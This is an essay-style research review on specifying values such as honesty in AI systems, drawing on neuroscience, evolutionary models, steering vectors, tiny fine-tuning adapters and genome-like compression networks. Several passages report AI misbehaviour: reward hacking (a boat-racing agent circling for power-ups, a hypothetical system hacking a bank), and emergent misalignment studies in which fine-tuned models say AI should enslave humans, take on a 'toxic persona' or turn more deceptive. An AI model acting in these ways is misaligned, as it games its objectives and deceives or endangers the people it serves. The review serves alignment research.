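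Stand-ins like this make rewards vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a learner earns high reward by a strategy the designer did not intend. Chen and Macosko describe an AI system that, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle endlessly collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, imagines rewarding a system for increasing a bank balance. He expects this to work well until the system becomes competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Unlike a fixed response, a badly specified reward can get worse as the rest of the system becomes more capable.

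Having many drives that compete with one another and switch off once satisfied may partly protect animals from reward hacking. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems lack these checks. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proposes combining built-in objectives that might offset one another's weaknesses. Neither work tests whether this would prevent reward hacking in a capable system.

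### Letting evolution choose the rewards

Engineers usually write a reward function by hand. Biologists often derive rewards from setpoints, such as a target body temperature, but *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these accounts still rely on evolution to supply the setpoints.

David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) simulated that process in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's situation and stayed fixed for life. The action network selected what the agent did, and learning changed its weights. An agent's reward was the change in its evaluation from one moment to the next. No reward came from outside the agent, so agents that inherited a bad evaluation network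 learned to do things that harmed them.

Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one. Those that did both generally lasted longest, and those that only learned did much better than those that only evolved. One likely reason is that a useful goal, such as getting closer to plants, is easier to specify than the right movement for every situation.

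Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) gave the idea a precise form in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They define the best reward function as

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, and h is the history of an agent that learns from r throughout its life in a randomly chosen environment. F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many lives. The agent observes only r, not F, and an outer loop selects r.

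In one experiment, fitness depended only on how often an agent ate, and the agent had to learn to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave some reward for opening boxes as well as for eating, so agents already knew how to open them when food appeared. In another experiment, an agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and agents did better if their reward also depended on thirst.

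The best reward for a learner with limited time can therefore differ from what the designer ultimately wants. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) cites this line of work as evidence that intuition alone does not always produce a good reward, and describes how Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) used evolutionary search to tune rewards based on game points. But these rewards also create new goals, so an agent that finds opening boxes rewarding may keep opening them when there is nothing to eat.

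### Learning rules

A learning rule determines how experience changes a system, and it can make some associations easier to learn than others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) gave rats flavored water while a light flashed and a device clicked. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavor afterward, whereas rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and the noise. A bias toward linking illness with taste is usually helpful, because bad food often causes illness. But the same bias can lead cancer patients to dislike whatever they ate before chemotherapy, even though they know the drug made them sick.

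In artificial networks, a plasticity rule changes each weight using signals available at that connection. One common form is

Δw = m(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

The change in the weight, Δw, depends on the activity of the sending unit, x, and of the receiving unit, y. The signal m controls the amount of learning, somewhat as dopamine does in the brain. The values A, B, C and D define the rule. If every connection has its own four values, the rule contains four numbers for each weight it produces, so it compresses nothing.

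Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, instead gave these numbers to the units and multiplied the sender's by the receiver's to get the values for each connection. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others then needs 4 × (100 + 100) = 800 numbers instead of 40,000. The researchers tuned the numbers with an evolutionary algorithm for agents in randomly generated mazes. Each agent started with random weights and could see only its immediate surroundings. In some very difficult mazes, agents with about 1,300 evolved numbers beat a Meta-LSTM with more than 20,000. A Meta-LSTM is a recurrent network that adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed.

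Other researchers have searched for learning rules that work across many kinds of task. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) found one in toy environments that also worked on Atari games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, followed it with DiscoRL, in which a neural network called the meta-network uses an agent's rewards and predictions to determine how the agent should update itself. Some of these predictions have no preset meaning, so the search can find a use for them. Many agents learn with the same meta-network, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance.

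The first rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, came from a search on 103 environments. Oh and colleagues tested both on games that neither search had included, such as NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks and that it improved as the search included more varied environments.

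A search like this takes a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialized processor cores, and that finding Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that needed much less computation, evolving explicit formulas in about three days on ordinary processors. However, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) found that symbolic rules scale poorly when an algorithm is recurrent or has many inputs.

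A learned rule may also do less well in conditions unlike those that produced it. Gaspard tried Disco103 on six tasks with much smaller agents than DiscoRL's, and it beat DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on only two of them. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103, which came from single-agent environments, alongside partners that were also learning. In short navigation runs, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent was put back with its original, untrained partner, the pair scored 0.12 lower than before training. The partner's learning had hidden a decline in the agent's skill. Other results were more favorable. Disco103 overtook a standard method in navigation after eight times as much training, and in a cooking game its agents worked better with unfamiliar partners.

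DiscoRL also takes the reward as an input, so someone still has to choose the goal. DiscoRL affects how well an agent learns to pursue it.

### Byrnes's division of the brain

Byrnes assigns these kinds of built-in content to different parts of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. By this he means that their outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and improve only through learning. He calls these areas the Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution has shaped for specific purposes. Some produce behavior directly, as when a mouse flees a looming shape. Others send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.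 (The writer of Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialized cost functions to train different parts of the cortex.)

A brain that learns from scratch can still have innate structure. Byrnes accepts that genes specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. On his account, scaffolds and learning rules belong to the Learning Subsystem, while fixed responses and rewards belong to the Steering Subsystem.

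The division would explain why mammals process vision in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. The cortex may learn to recognize a diving bird, but genes cannot connect the neurons that do this to an escape circuit, because they cannot specify in advance which neurons those will be. The superior colliculus can have a cruder detector in a predictable place, so genes can connect it to the circuit.

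Byrnes supports his view partly with research suggesting that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements but takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He also points to the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals. The genome is too small to specify all their connections, so he infers that the fine wiring is random and that later stages must learn to use it. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a comparable structure.

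Chen and Macosko base another argument on recent atlases of the mouse brain, which show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions, while the cortex and cerebellum repeat a smaller set many times. We would expect this pattern if innate drives need many specialized circuits and learning needs many copies of a general one. The atlases are independent evidence, but the interpretation is less independent because Byrnes inspired it and helped during the writing. A region with few cell types could also store innate content in the connections between its neurons.

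Many researchers think the cortex has more innate content than Byrnes allows. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker argue for specialized mental mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. Others compare evolution to pretraining, which would give the cortex useful abilities from the start. Psychologists have found that infants a few months old seem to expect hidden objects to still exist. Byrnes replies that even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and that the brainstem may account for abilities present at birth.

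Studies of the visual cortex offer evidence for both innate structure and learning. In 1963 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that kittens with no visual experience already have cortical neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. These responses may come from genes or from spontaneous activity in the retina that trained the neurons before the eyes opened. Zador treats face recognition as an innate scaffold, citing monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. But when Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys without letting them see faces, the animals did not develop the usual face areas, and they looked more at hands than at faces.

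A decisive test would block neural activity in a developing mammal and then check whether its cortex could do anything useful. The zebrafish experiment with tricaine came close, but the fish's response to motion depends mainly on circuits outside its counterpart of the cortex. The strongest form of Byrnes's claim is therefore unproven. A designer can rely on the weaker claim that genes do not provide ready-made neurons for ideas such as debt or popularity, and few of Byrnes's critics would dispute it.

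### When selection favors innate responses

Zador's comparison of two species, in which the one that is nearly competent at birth wins, assumes that learning leads to the same level of performance in the end. Learning can win if it leads to a higher one. Suppose an innate strategy gives 80% performance throughout life, while a learner manages 50% for a month and 98% after that. The learner falls 30 points behind in the first month and gains 18 points in each later month, so it comes out ahead if it lives longer than about 2.7 months. (This ignores the young that die while still learning.)

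The biologist David Stephens showed in 1991 that learning is most useful when the environment changes between generations but stays fairly stable within a lifetime, as the location of fruit trees does. If it changes rapidly within a lifetime, whatever the animal learns soon goes out of date.

Learned behavior can also become innate over many generations, even though animals do not genetically inherit what their parents learned. James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that animals able to learn a useful behavior survive to reproduce, which gives selection time to favor those that need less learning. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it with a simple model.

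An animal in their model has 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million (2²⁰) possible settings is useful. A nearly correct setting is worth no more than a completely wrong one. Without learning, a population of 1,000 random animals would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the right setting, and mating would probably break it up.

Hinton and Nowlan let genes leave some switches undecided. At the start, each gene has a one-in-four chance of being right, a one-in-four chance of being wrong and a one-in-two chance of being undecided. Each animal gets 1,000 trials, in which it sets its undecided switches at random, and it stops if it finds the right combination. Its fitness is 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials left. An animal with even one wrong gene can never succeed and has a fitness of 1. With no wrong genes and k undecided switches, the chance of success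 on each trial is 1 in 2ᵏ, which gives these averages:

| Undecided switches, with none wrong | Chance of success per trial | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 19.9 |
| 0 | Certain | 20 |

Only about three animals in the first generation have no wrong genes, since (3/4)²⁰ is roughly 0.3%, and each typically has about 13 undecided switches. Even so, there is about a 40% chance that at least one animal in that generation finds the right setting. Learning turns an isolated peak in fitness into a slope that selection can climb, because each additional correct gene helps an animal succeed sooner.

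In the simulation, wrong genes soon disappeared, but many undecided ones remained after 50 generations. The table helps explain why. Going from five undecided switches to none raises fitness by only about 3%, so selection only weakly favors replacing the last bit of learning. The model is also an extreme case because partly correct settings have no value. If they had some, evolution would need less help from learning, and learning could even slow evolution by hiding differences between genes.

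Ackley and Littman saw a similar shift in one long-lived population. At first, selection mainly preserved the genes that made agents evaluate plants as good. Later it preserved the genes that made them approach plants from birth, while the evaluation genes began to vary more. Agents had learned the behavior from the built-in reward until evolution produced a fixed response.

### Choosing for a reflex or a value

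A fixed response is the best choice for a narrow reflex when the trigger has a known form and the right action stays the same. For example, a machine must stop when someone presses its emergency button. The signal arrives on a known wire, and the designer would not want the machine to learn by trial and error when to stop.

Honesty has no such trigger, because nobody could list every situation in which a system might mislead someone, and the honest thing to do differs between them. A scaffold might help a system learn what people believe, and a better learning rule might help it learn faster, but both would be just as useful for deceiving people. A reward suits a broad value best of the four, because it can favor honest behavior in situations that nobody listed, while the system learns what honesty involves.

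The reward still has to depend on something the system can detect. A mouse can use touch as a sign of company, but no sensor detects honesty. The designer also cannot know in advance where in the network a learned concept of honesty will form. Byrnes lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants as one that engineers might try to build, but says no one knows how to implement it. If the detector of honesty is crude, training could produce a system that satisfies the detector without being honest.

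## How much information a disposition needs

A designer who wants something better than a crude detector of honesty needs to know how much information specifying it would take. The amount seems encouragingly small, since the human genome holds at most about 0.75 gigabytes and most people come to care about honesty and kindness.

### The genome as a limit on values

A person's values come from inheritance and experience. If an AI system can get the experience as data, a designer only has to supply the inherited part, which can contain no more information than the genome. Some alignment researchers think the inherited part is smaller still, because much of the genome builds bodies, and humans share many of those genes with species that have nothing like human values. They estimate that the inherited generators of human values are no more complex than tens or hundreds of fuzzy face detectors.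 These generators produce values from experience, so the values can be complicated even if the generators are simple.

The 0.75-gigabyte limit is sound if whatever reads the genome already has a human egg and somewhere for it to develop. The lower estimate is much less reliable, because it is hard to know which genes are irrelevant to values. Thyroid hormones affect mood, for example, and a species that felt no pain would probably care about different things. Even a gene that humans share with plants could help produce a human value.

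The limit also applies only to what people inherit, such as the reward circuits in the steering part of the brain and the rules by which the rest of the brain learns. An adult's values also depend on decades of experience. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 420 million seconds. If the brain kept 15 bits from each second, experience would have contributed more information than the genome can hold. Stone Age people had nearly the same genes as people today and presumably lived by quite different values.

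The essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* also treats the genome as an upper limit, but points out that this assumes a great deal of computing. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. To get from DNA to values, such a program would have to simulate whole societies of people and then study them. For a system only slightly more capable than humans, the essay estimates that a usable description would take between 100 megabytes and a terabyte. The low end is roughly the content of twenty large textbooks on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, and the high end allows a hundred textbooks on each of a hundred subjects.

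These are guesses about how much a system would need to read to look after people competently, which is not quite the same as the amount of information in people's values. They also assume that the system can consult a language model without this counting toward the total. A commenter on the essay says that specifying human values would take much less information if the system already had a snapshot of the internet.

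### Conditional description length

The commenter's point applies to any estimate of this kind. Specifying something to a system that already has certain knowledge can take far fewer bits than describing it from scratch. The number of bits needed given that knowledge is called the conditional description length.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a version of it for tasks. A task T consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of reaching a score of δ, for a program that can use a model with weights θ, is

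C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

This quantity is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ with access to the model. Without the model, the shortest such program has length C(T_δ), and the difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task.

A steering direction shows how large that difference can be. Each layer of a language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations, and some character traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Adding a multiple of such a direction while the model runs, which researchers call steering, strengthens or weakens the trait. Suppose a model has 4,096 activations at each position in the text, and someone finds a direction that makes it kinder. At 16 bits per number, the direction takes

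4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits = 8 kilobytes.

Those 8 kilobytes work because training has already shaped the later layers to produce kind text when the activations move in that direction. They contain no description of kindness, and the same numbers would not have this effect in an untrained model or in one whose training had arranged its activations differently.

The description can be even shorter if the reader has more to start with. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, to find about 2.1 million features in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Picking one from a numbered list takes log₂ 2,100,000 ≈ 21 bits, plus a few more to set its strength. The short description works only for someone who has both GPT-4o and the list.

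A commenter on the essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* makes the same point with elephants. A language model probably has one direction, or very few, for elephants too. But nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number, because the number would only specify how much "elephant" to add, and the alien would have no such concept to adjust.

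Another commenter replies that the size of the model still sets some limit. A model with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes, and it contains a decent approximation of human ideas of goodness along with everything else it knows. In general, the description length of a value is at most that of the model plus that of the value given the model:

K(value) ≤ K(model) + K(value | model) + a small constant

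This is correct, but 8 gigabytes is more than ten times the capacity of the human genome, so the limit is loose. Nobody yet knows what fraction of a model's weights is needed to represent its concept of goodness.

### The low-dimensional bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes that human values can be learned from behavior only because evolution squeezed motivation through a small number of channels. Its main support is a theorem that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. They studied a learner that watches an expert and tries to do as well as the expert, without knowing what reward the expert is pursuing. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the situation, and showed that a sufficient number of demonstrations is

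m = 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε is the shortfall in reward that the learner may have, and δ is the acceptable probability of missing that target. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead rewards matter, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. The essay uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 10 features, this gives

m = 20 / (0.01 × 0.0001) × ln 400 ≈ 120 million

and with 1,000 features,

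m = 2,000 / (0.01 × 0.0001) × ln 40,000 ≈ 21 billion.

These figures are numbers of demonstrations that are enough for learning; the wording in the essay's footnote is "it suffices". The essay nonetheless treats them as minimums and concludes that if complex values need at least 20 billion demonstrations, "we are doomed". The theorem does not support that conclusion, because a learner might manage with far fewer. Ruling that out would take a theorem that proves a lower bound.

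A small change to the calculation shows how loose the figures are. The factor of k at the front comes from keeping the combined error across all the features small. But Abbeel and Ng also assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The error in the total reward therefore cannot exceed the largest error in any one feature. It is enough to estimate every feature to within ε/2 and then match those estimates equally closely, which takes

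m = 2 / (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. That is about 12 million for 10 features and 21 million for 1,000. A hundredfold increase in the number of features now less than doubles the number of demonstrations, so most of the supposed advantage of low-dimensional values disappears.

The number of features is also a poor measure of how much information a value contains. The theorem assumes the features are already given. Adding the feature "this statement is honest" increases k by only one, but almost all the difficulty lies in defining that feature. The essay's author accepts in the comments that each dimension could have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

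Another commenter questions whether the genome explains the simplicity of human values at all. A brain with simple reward circuits can learn complicated values from complicated experience, just as an AI system with a simple training objective can. Any effective learner also needs a strong preference for simple solutions, so fairly simple values could result even without a genetic bottleneck.

Human values may still have few dimensions. The essay suggests testing this by asking people to make many comparisons that involve their values and tracking how well their earlier choices predict later ones. If values have about 10 dimensions, the author expects the predictions to stop improving much after about 150 comparisons. The results would be better evidence than the theorem.

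### Small changes to trained models

Experiments with language models measure conditional description length more directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, steering directions for character traits. An automated process starts from a written description of a trait and collects responses that show it and responses that do not. The persona vector is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. Developers can add the vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or use it to monitor how strongly the trait is present.

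One direction may not cover everything people mean by the trait's name. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of its answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction from the original model raised the honesty score to between 75% and 79%, well above its original level, but more than 20% of the model's answers were still misaligned.

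Other methods change the weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two much thinner trainable matrices. In the smallest version, a rank-one adapter, these are a single column and a single row. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

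W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and capture the directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the few numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices in the model can share.

Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. Accuracy reached 95% with 120 numbers. In another set of runs, the untrained model already scored 88.2% and training with 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%, so the size of the gain depends on the test conditions. Training the model to imitate worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model absorb many irrelevant details of each solution, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and that bit is relevant to the task.

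Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit, as we would expect if the update mainly draws on abilities the model already has. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that there is very little information to find. It replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries a few settings of the numbers, checks how many problems the model solves with each, and uses the results to choose what to try next. Across ten models, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning when there were four numbers or fewer, and its advantage was clearest on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

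Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. They counted the program's code and any data or weights it contains, but not standard software libraries. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score on math problems to 72.2%. Before adaptation, none of the three models they tested scored above 30% on these problems. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4.

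They also applied their methods to a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights. Its best math score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. The short programs therefore depend on what pretraining put into the weights. Post-training further reduced the amount of information needed. The pretrained SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6 gigabytes, to reach its best math score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits made little difference, although the post-training data had included problems from the same collection.

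All these lengths are upper limits, because no procedure can prove in general that a program is the shortest one. They also leave out the work of finding the program. Thirteen numbers are easy to store, but Morris and colleagues had to run the model on thousands of problems to choose them.

### Emergent misalignment

Honesty is a disposition rather than an ability like math or translation. The best evidence that small changes can set dispositions is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behavior broadly.

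Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that these answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but only 6% of responses to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code.

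Many kinds of bad example have this effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education raised the misaligned share of OLMo 3 7B's answers from under 5% to over 40%, on questions to which the original model had given aligned answers. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for inaccurate answers. A reward carries much less information than written examples, so they concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

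Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect in eight models, each trained on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of misconduct, excluding questions on the subject of the training data. They scored each change as a fraction of the room left for the model to get worse, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training on good answers instead gave an average of −0.023, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the effect. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a single rank-one adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

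A small update does not always work, and the adapters had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B. Unusually, most of this model's layers combine information from different parts of the text without standard attention. The adapters did not change the components that do this, which may explain the small effect. Ministral's high score may overstate its change in disposition, because the model also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability.

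### What the small changes draw on

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before a model is trained on bad advice. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. These differences gave a set of directions for each of four unrelated subjects, and the sets overlapped strongly. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the measured directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

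This is good evidence that bad training uses an existing distinction between kinds of speaker, at least in the one model Nadaf studied. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the intervention was not selective. The model had also already been instruction-trained, so the distinction might not come from pretraining. Nadaf also could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code in the model's answers. Both kinds of code produced some misalignment, and the educational code produced slightly more.

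Individual features can have similar effects. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in models with bad training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a feature in Gemma 3 27B that raised misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Even among the features the researchers selected as likely candidates, only about 20% caused misalignment.

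Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A steering direction can be short because the model was trained on a great deal of text about such characters, and the direction only has to select them. The link to particular documents is less certain, because fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment, although fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did.

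A model's state before fine-tuning only partly predicts its behavior afterward. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. The activations accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. They also cite a finding that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than one that misbehaves only on the narrow task, which may help explain why emergent misalignment is so broad.

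In emergent misalignment, bad conduct on one subject can spread to others. Good conduct might spread the same way, a possibility that a commenter on the bottleneck essay calls "emergent alignment". Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to reverse misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which also shows how easily later training can overwrite a disposition.

A single good-to-bad direction would leave out a lot, however. In Domingues and colleagues' results, one shared component accounted for 77.5% of the variation across the eight kinds of misconduct, but deception varied partly independently. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 on average but 0.425 for deception. It was already deceptive in 70% of the test cases before training, and the rate rose by about 12 percentage points. Judging the model by its overall score would miss most of the change in its honesty.

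### The size of a value

The estimates in this area differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion, largely because they assume different starting points.

| What the description specifies | What the reader already has | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The inherited part of human values | A human egg, a place to develop and an upbringing | At most 0.75 gigabytes |
| How to look after people | Roughly human intelligence and a language model | 100 megabytes to 1 terabyte |
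| More kindness | A trained model with 4,096 activations per position | 8 kilobytes |
| Grade-school math at 72% accuracy | Olmo3-32B | 545 bytes |
| Grade-school math at 91% accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the TinyLoRA code | 26 bytes |
| A toxic persona | GPT-4o and a list of its features | About 21 bits |

The small figures at the bottom are real, and they matter to anyone adjusting a finished model. Once a model has a concept of honesty, making it behave more honestly may take only a few kilobytes. But the figures include only the information needed to select that concept, which the model learned from an enormous amount of text, so they do not show that honesty itself is simple.

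They also depend on how exact the result has to be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could measure task complexity because they could score every answer. No one has a scoring rule that covers every form of dishonesty, so nobody can yet measure C(T_δ | θ) for honesty at a δ of 90%, let alone 99.9%. The first improvements may take few bits and the last ones may take very many, as with SmolLM3's 6 gigabytes.

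Researchers disagree about how much those last bits matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has compared values to a phone number, because dialing 90% of the digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* replies that most knowledge about caring for people is secondary, and that a parent who makes a few minor mistakes can still raise a healthy child. The phone number is the better comparison if a powerful optimizer will exploit any error in the description, but not if the system corrects itself in response to complaints.

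A compressed prior cannot use these shortcuts, because before learning begins there is no honesty direction to strengthen and no list of features to choose from. The designer has to specify something that leads the system to form the concept of honesty and then attach a motive to it. We can't tell from the measurements on trained models how many bits that would take.

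## Compressing a trained network into a small generator

To test how much a short description can specify before learning begins, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small genomic network, or g-network, to generate the weights of a much larger phenotype network, or p-network. They then measured how well the p-network did a task with those weights and no further training. This score is the p-network's innate performance.

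### From labels to weights

A g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. To build a p-network, a program runs the g-network once for every possible connection. The g-network's parameters represent the genome, and running it represents development. Each label is a string of binary digits, each indicating whether the neuron has a particular molecular tag. Shuvaev and colleagues took this idea from the surface molecules that guide how real neurons connect, though they do not offer it as a realistic model of development.

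Their simplest p-network recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. It has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), 800 hidden units and ten outputs. With one threshold, or bias, for each hidden and output unit, it has

784 × 800 + 800 × 10 + 800 + 10 = 636,010 parameters.

Every unit has a ten-bit label. For a pixel, five bits give the horizontal position and five give the vertical position. Both are in Gray code, a way of writing numbers in binary so that consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. In ordinary binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so all three bits change. In Gray code they are 010 and 110. Neighboring pixels therefore have similar labels, which makes it easy for the g-network to give them similar weights. The order of the hidden units has no meaning, so their labels are ordinary binary numbers from 1 to 800. Each output unit's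 label has a single 1, whose position depends on which digit the unit represents.

To get the weight from the pixel at position (3, 4) to hidden unit 5, the program joins their labels into 00010 00110 0000000101 and feeds these 20 digits to the g-network, which returns the weight.

Shuvaev and colleagues used one g-network for each of the two weight matrices and another for the hidden units' biases. In the version they call GN30, a g-network for weights has 20 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and one output. Including its own biases, it has

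(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) = 951 parameters.

Two of these together have 1,902 parameters, and the bias generator adds 61. The researchers stored the ten output biases directly, because a generator for them would have been larger than the biases. The total is 1,973 parameters, so the compression ratio is 636,010 ÷ 1,973 ≈ 322.

### Training the two networks in turn

The goal is to find a genome G that minimizes

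J(G) = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀ is the error of the p-network before any training on the task, H is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how much error a designer would accept to save a given amount of information. Shuvaev and colleagues used the number of g-network parameters as a stand-in for H. In practice, they fixed the size of the g-network and minimized the error.

The obvious way to minimize the error is to generate a p-network, test it on some images, and pass the error signal back through the p-network into the g-network. In a 2022 preprint, Shuvaev and colleagues explain that they found this inefficient, because it meant generating every weight again for each small batch of images. They alternated between the two networks instead:

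1. Give the p-network random weights.
2. Train the p-network briefly on its task. For MNIST, each round used 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set.
3. Train the g-networks to reproduce the p-network's new weights. Each training example is a pair of labels, with the corresponding weight as the correct answer. A round used about 100,000 such examples for the largest matrix.
4. Generate a complete set of weights from the g-networks, put them into the p-network, and return to step 2.

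They repeated this for 500 rounds. Step 4 discards whatever the g-networks failed to reproduce, so the p-network always resumes training from weights that have a short description. Repetition steers it toward solutions that both work and compress well. By contrast, *Big2Small* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits small networks to the layers of a model that has already finished training. This method needs no training data, but it cannot adjust the weights to make them easier to compress.

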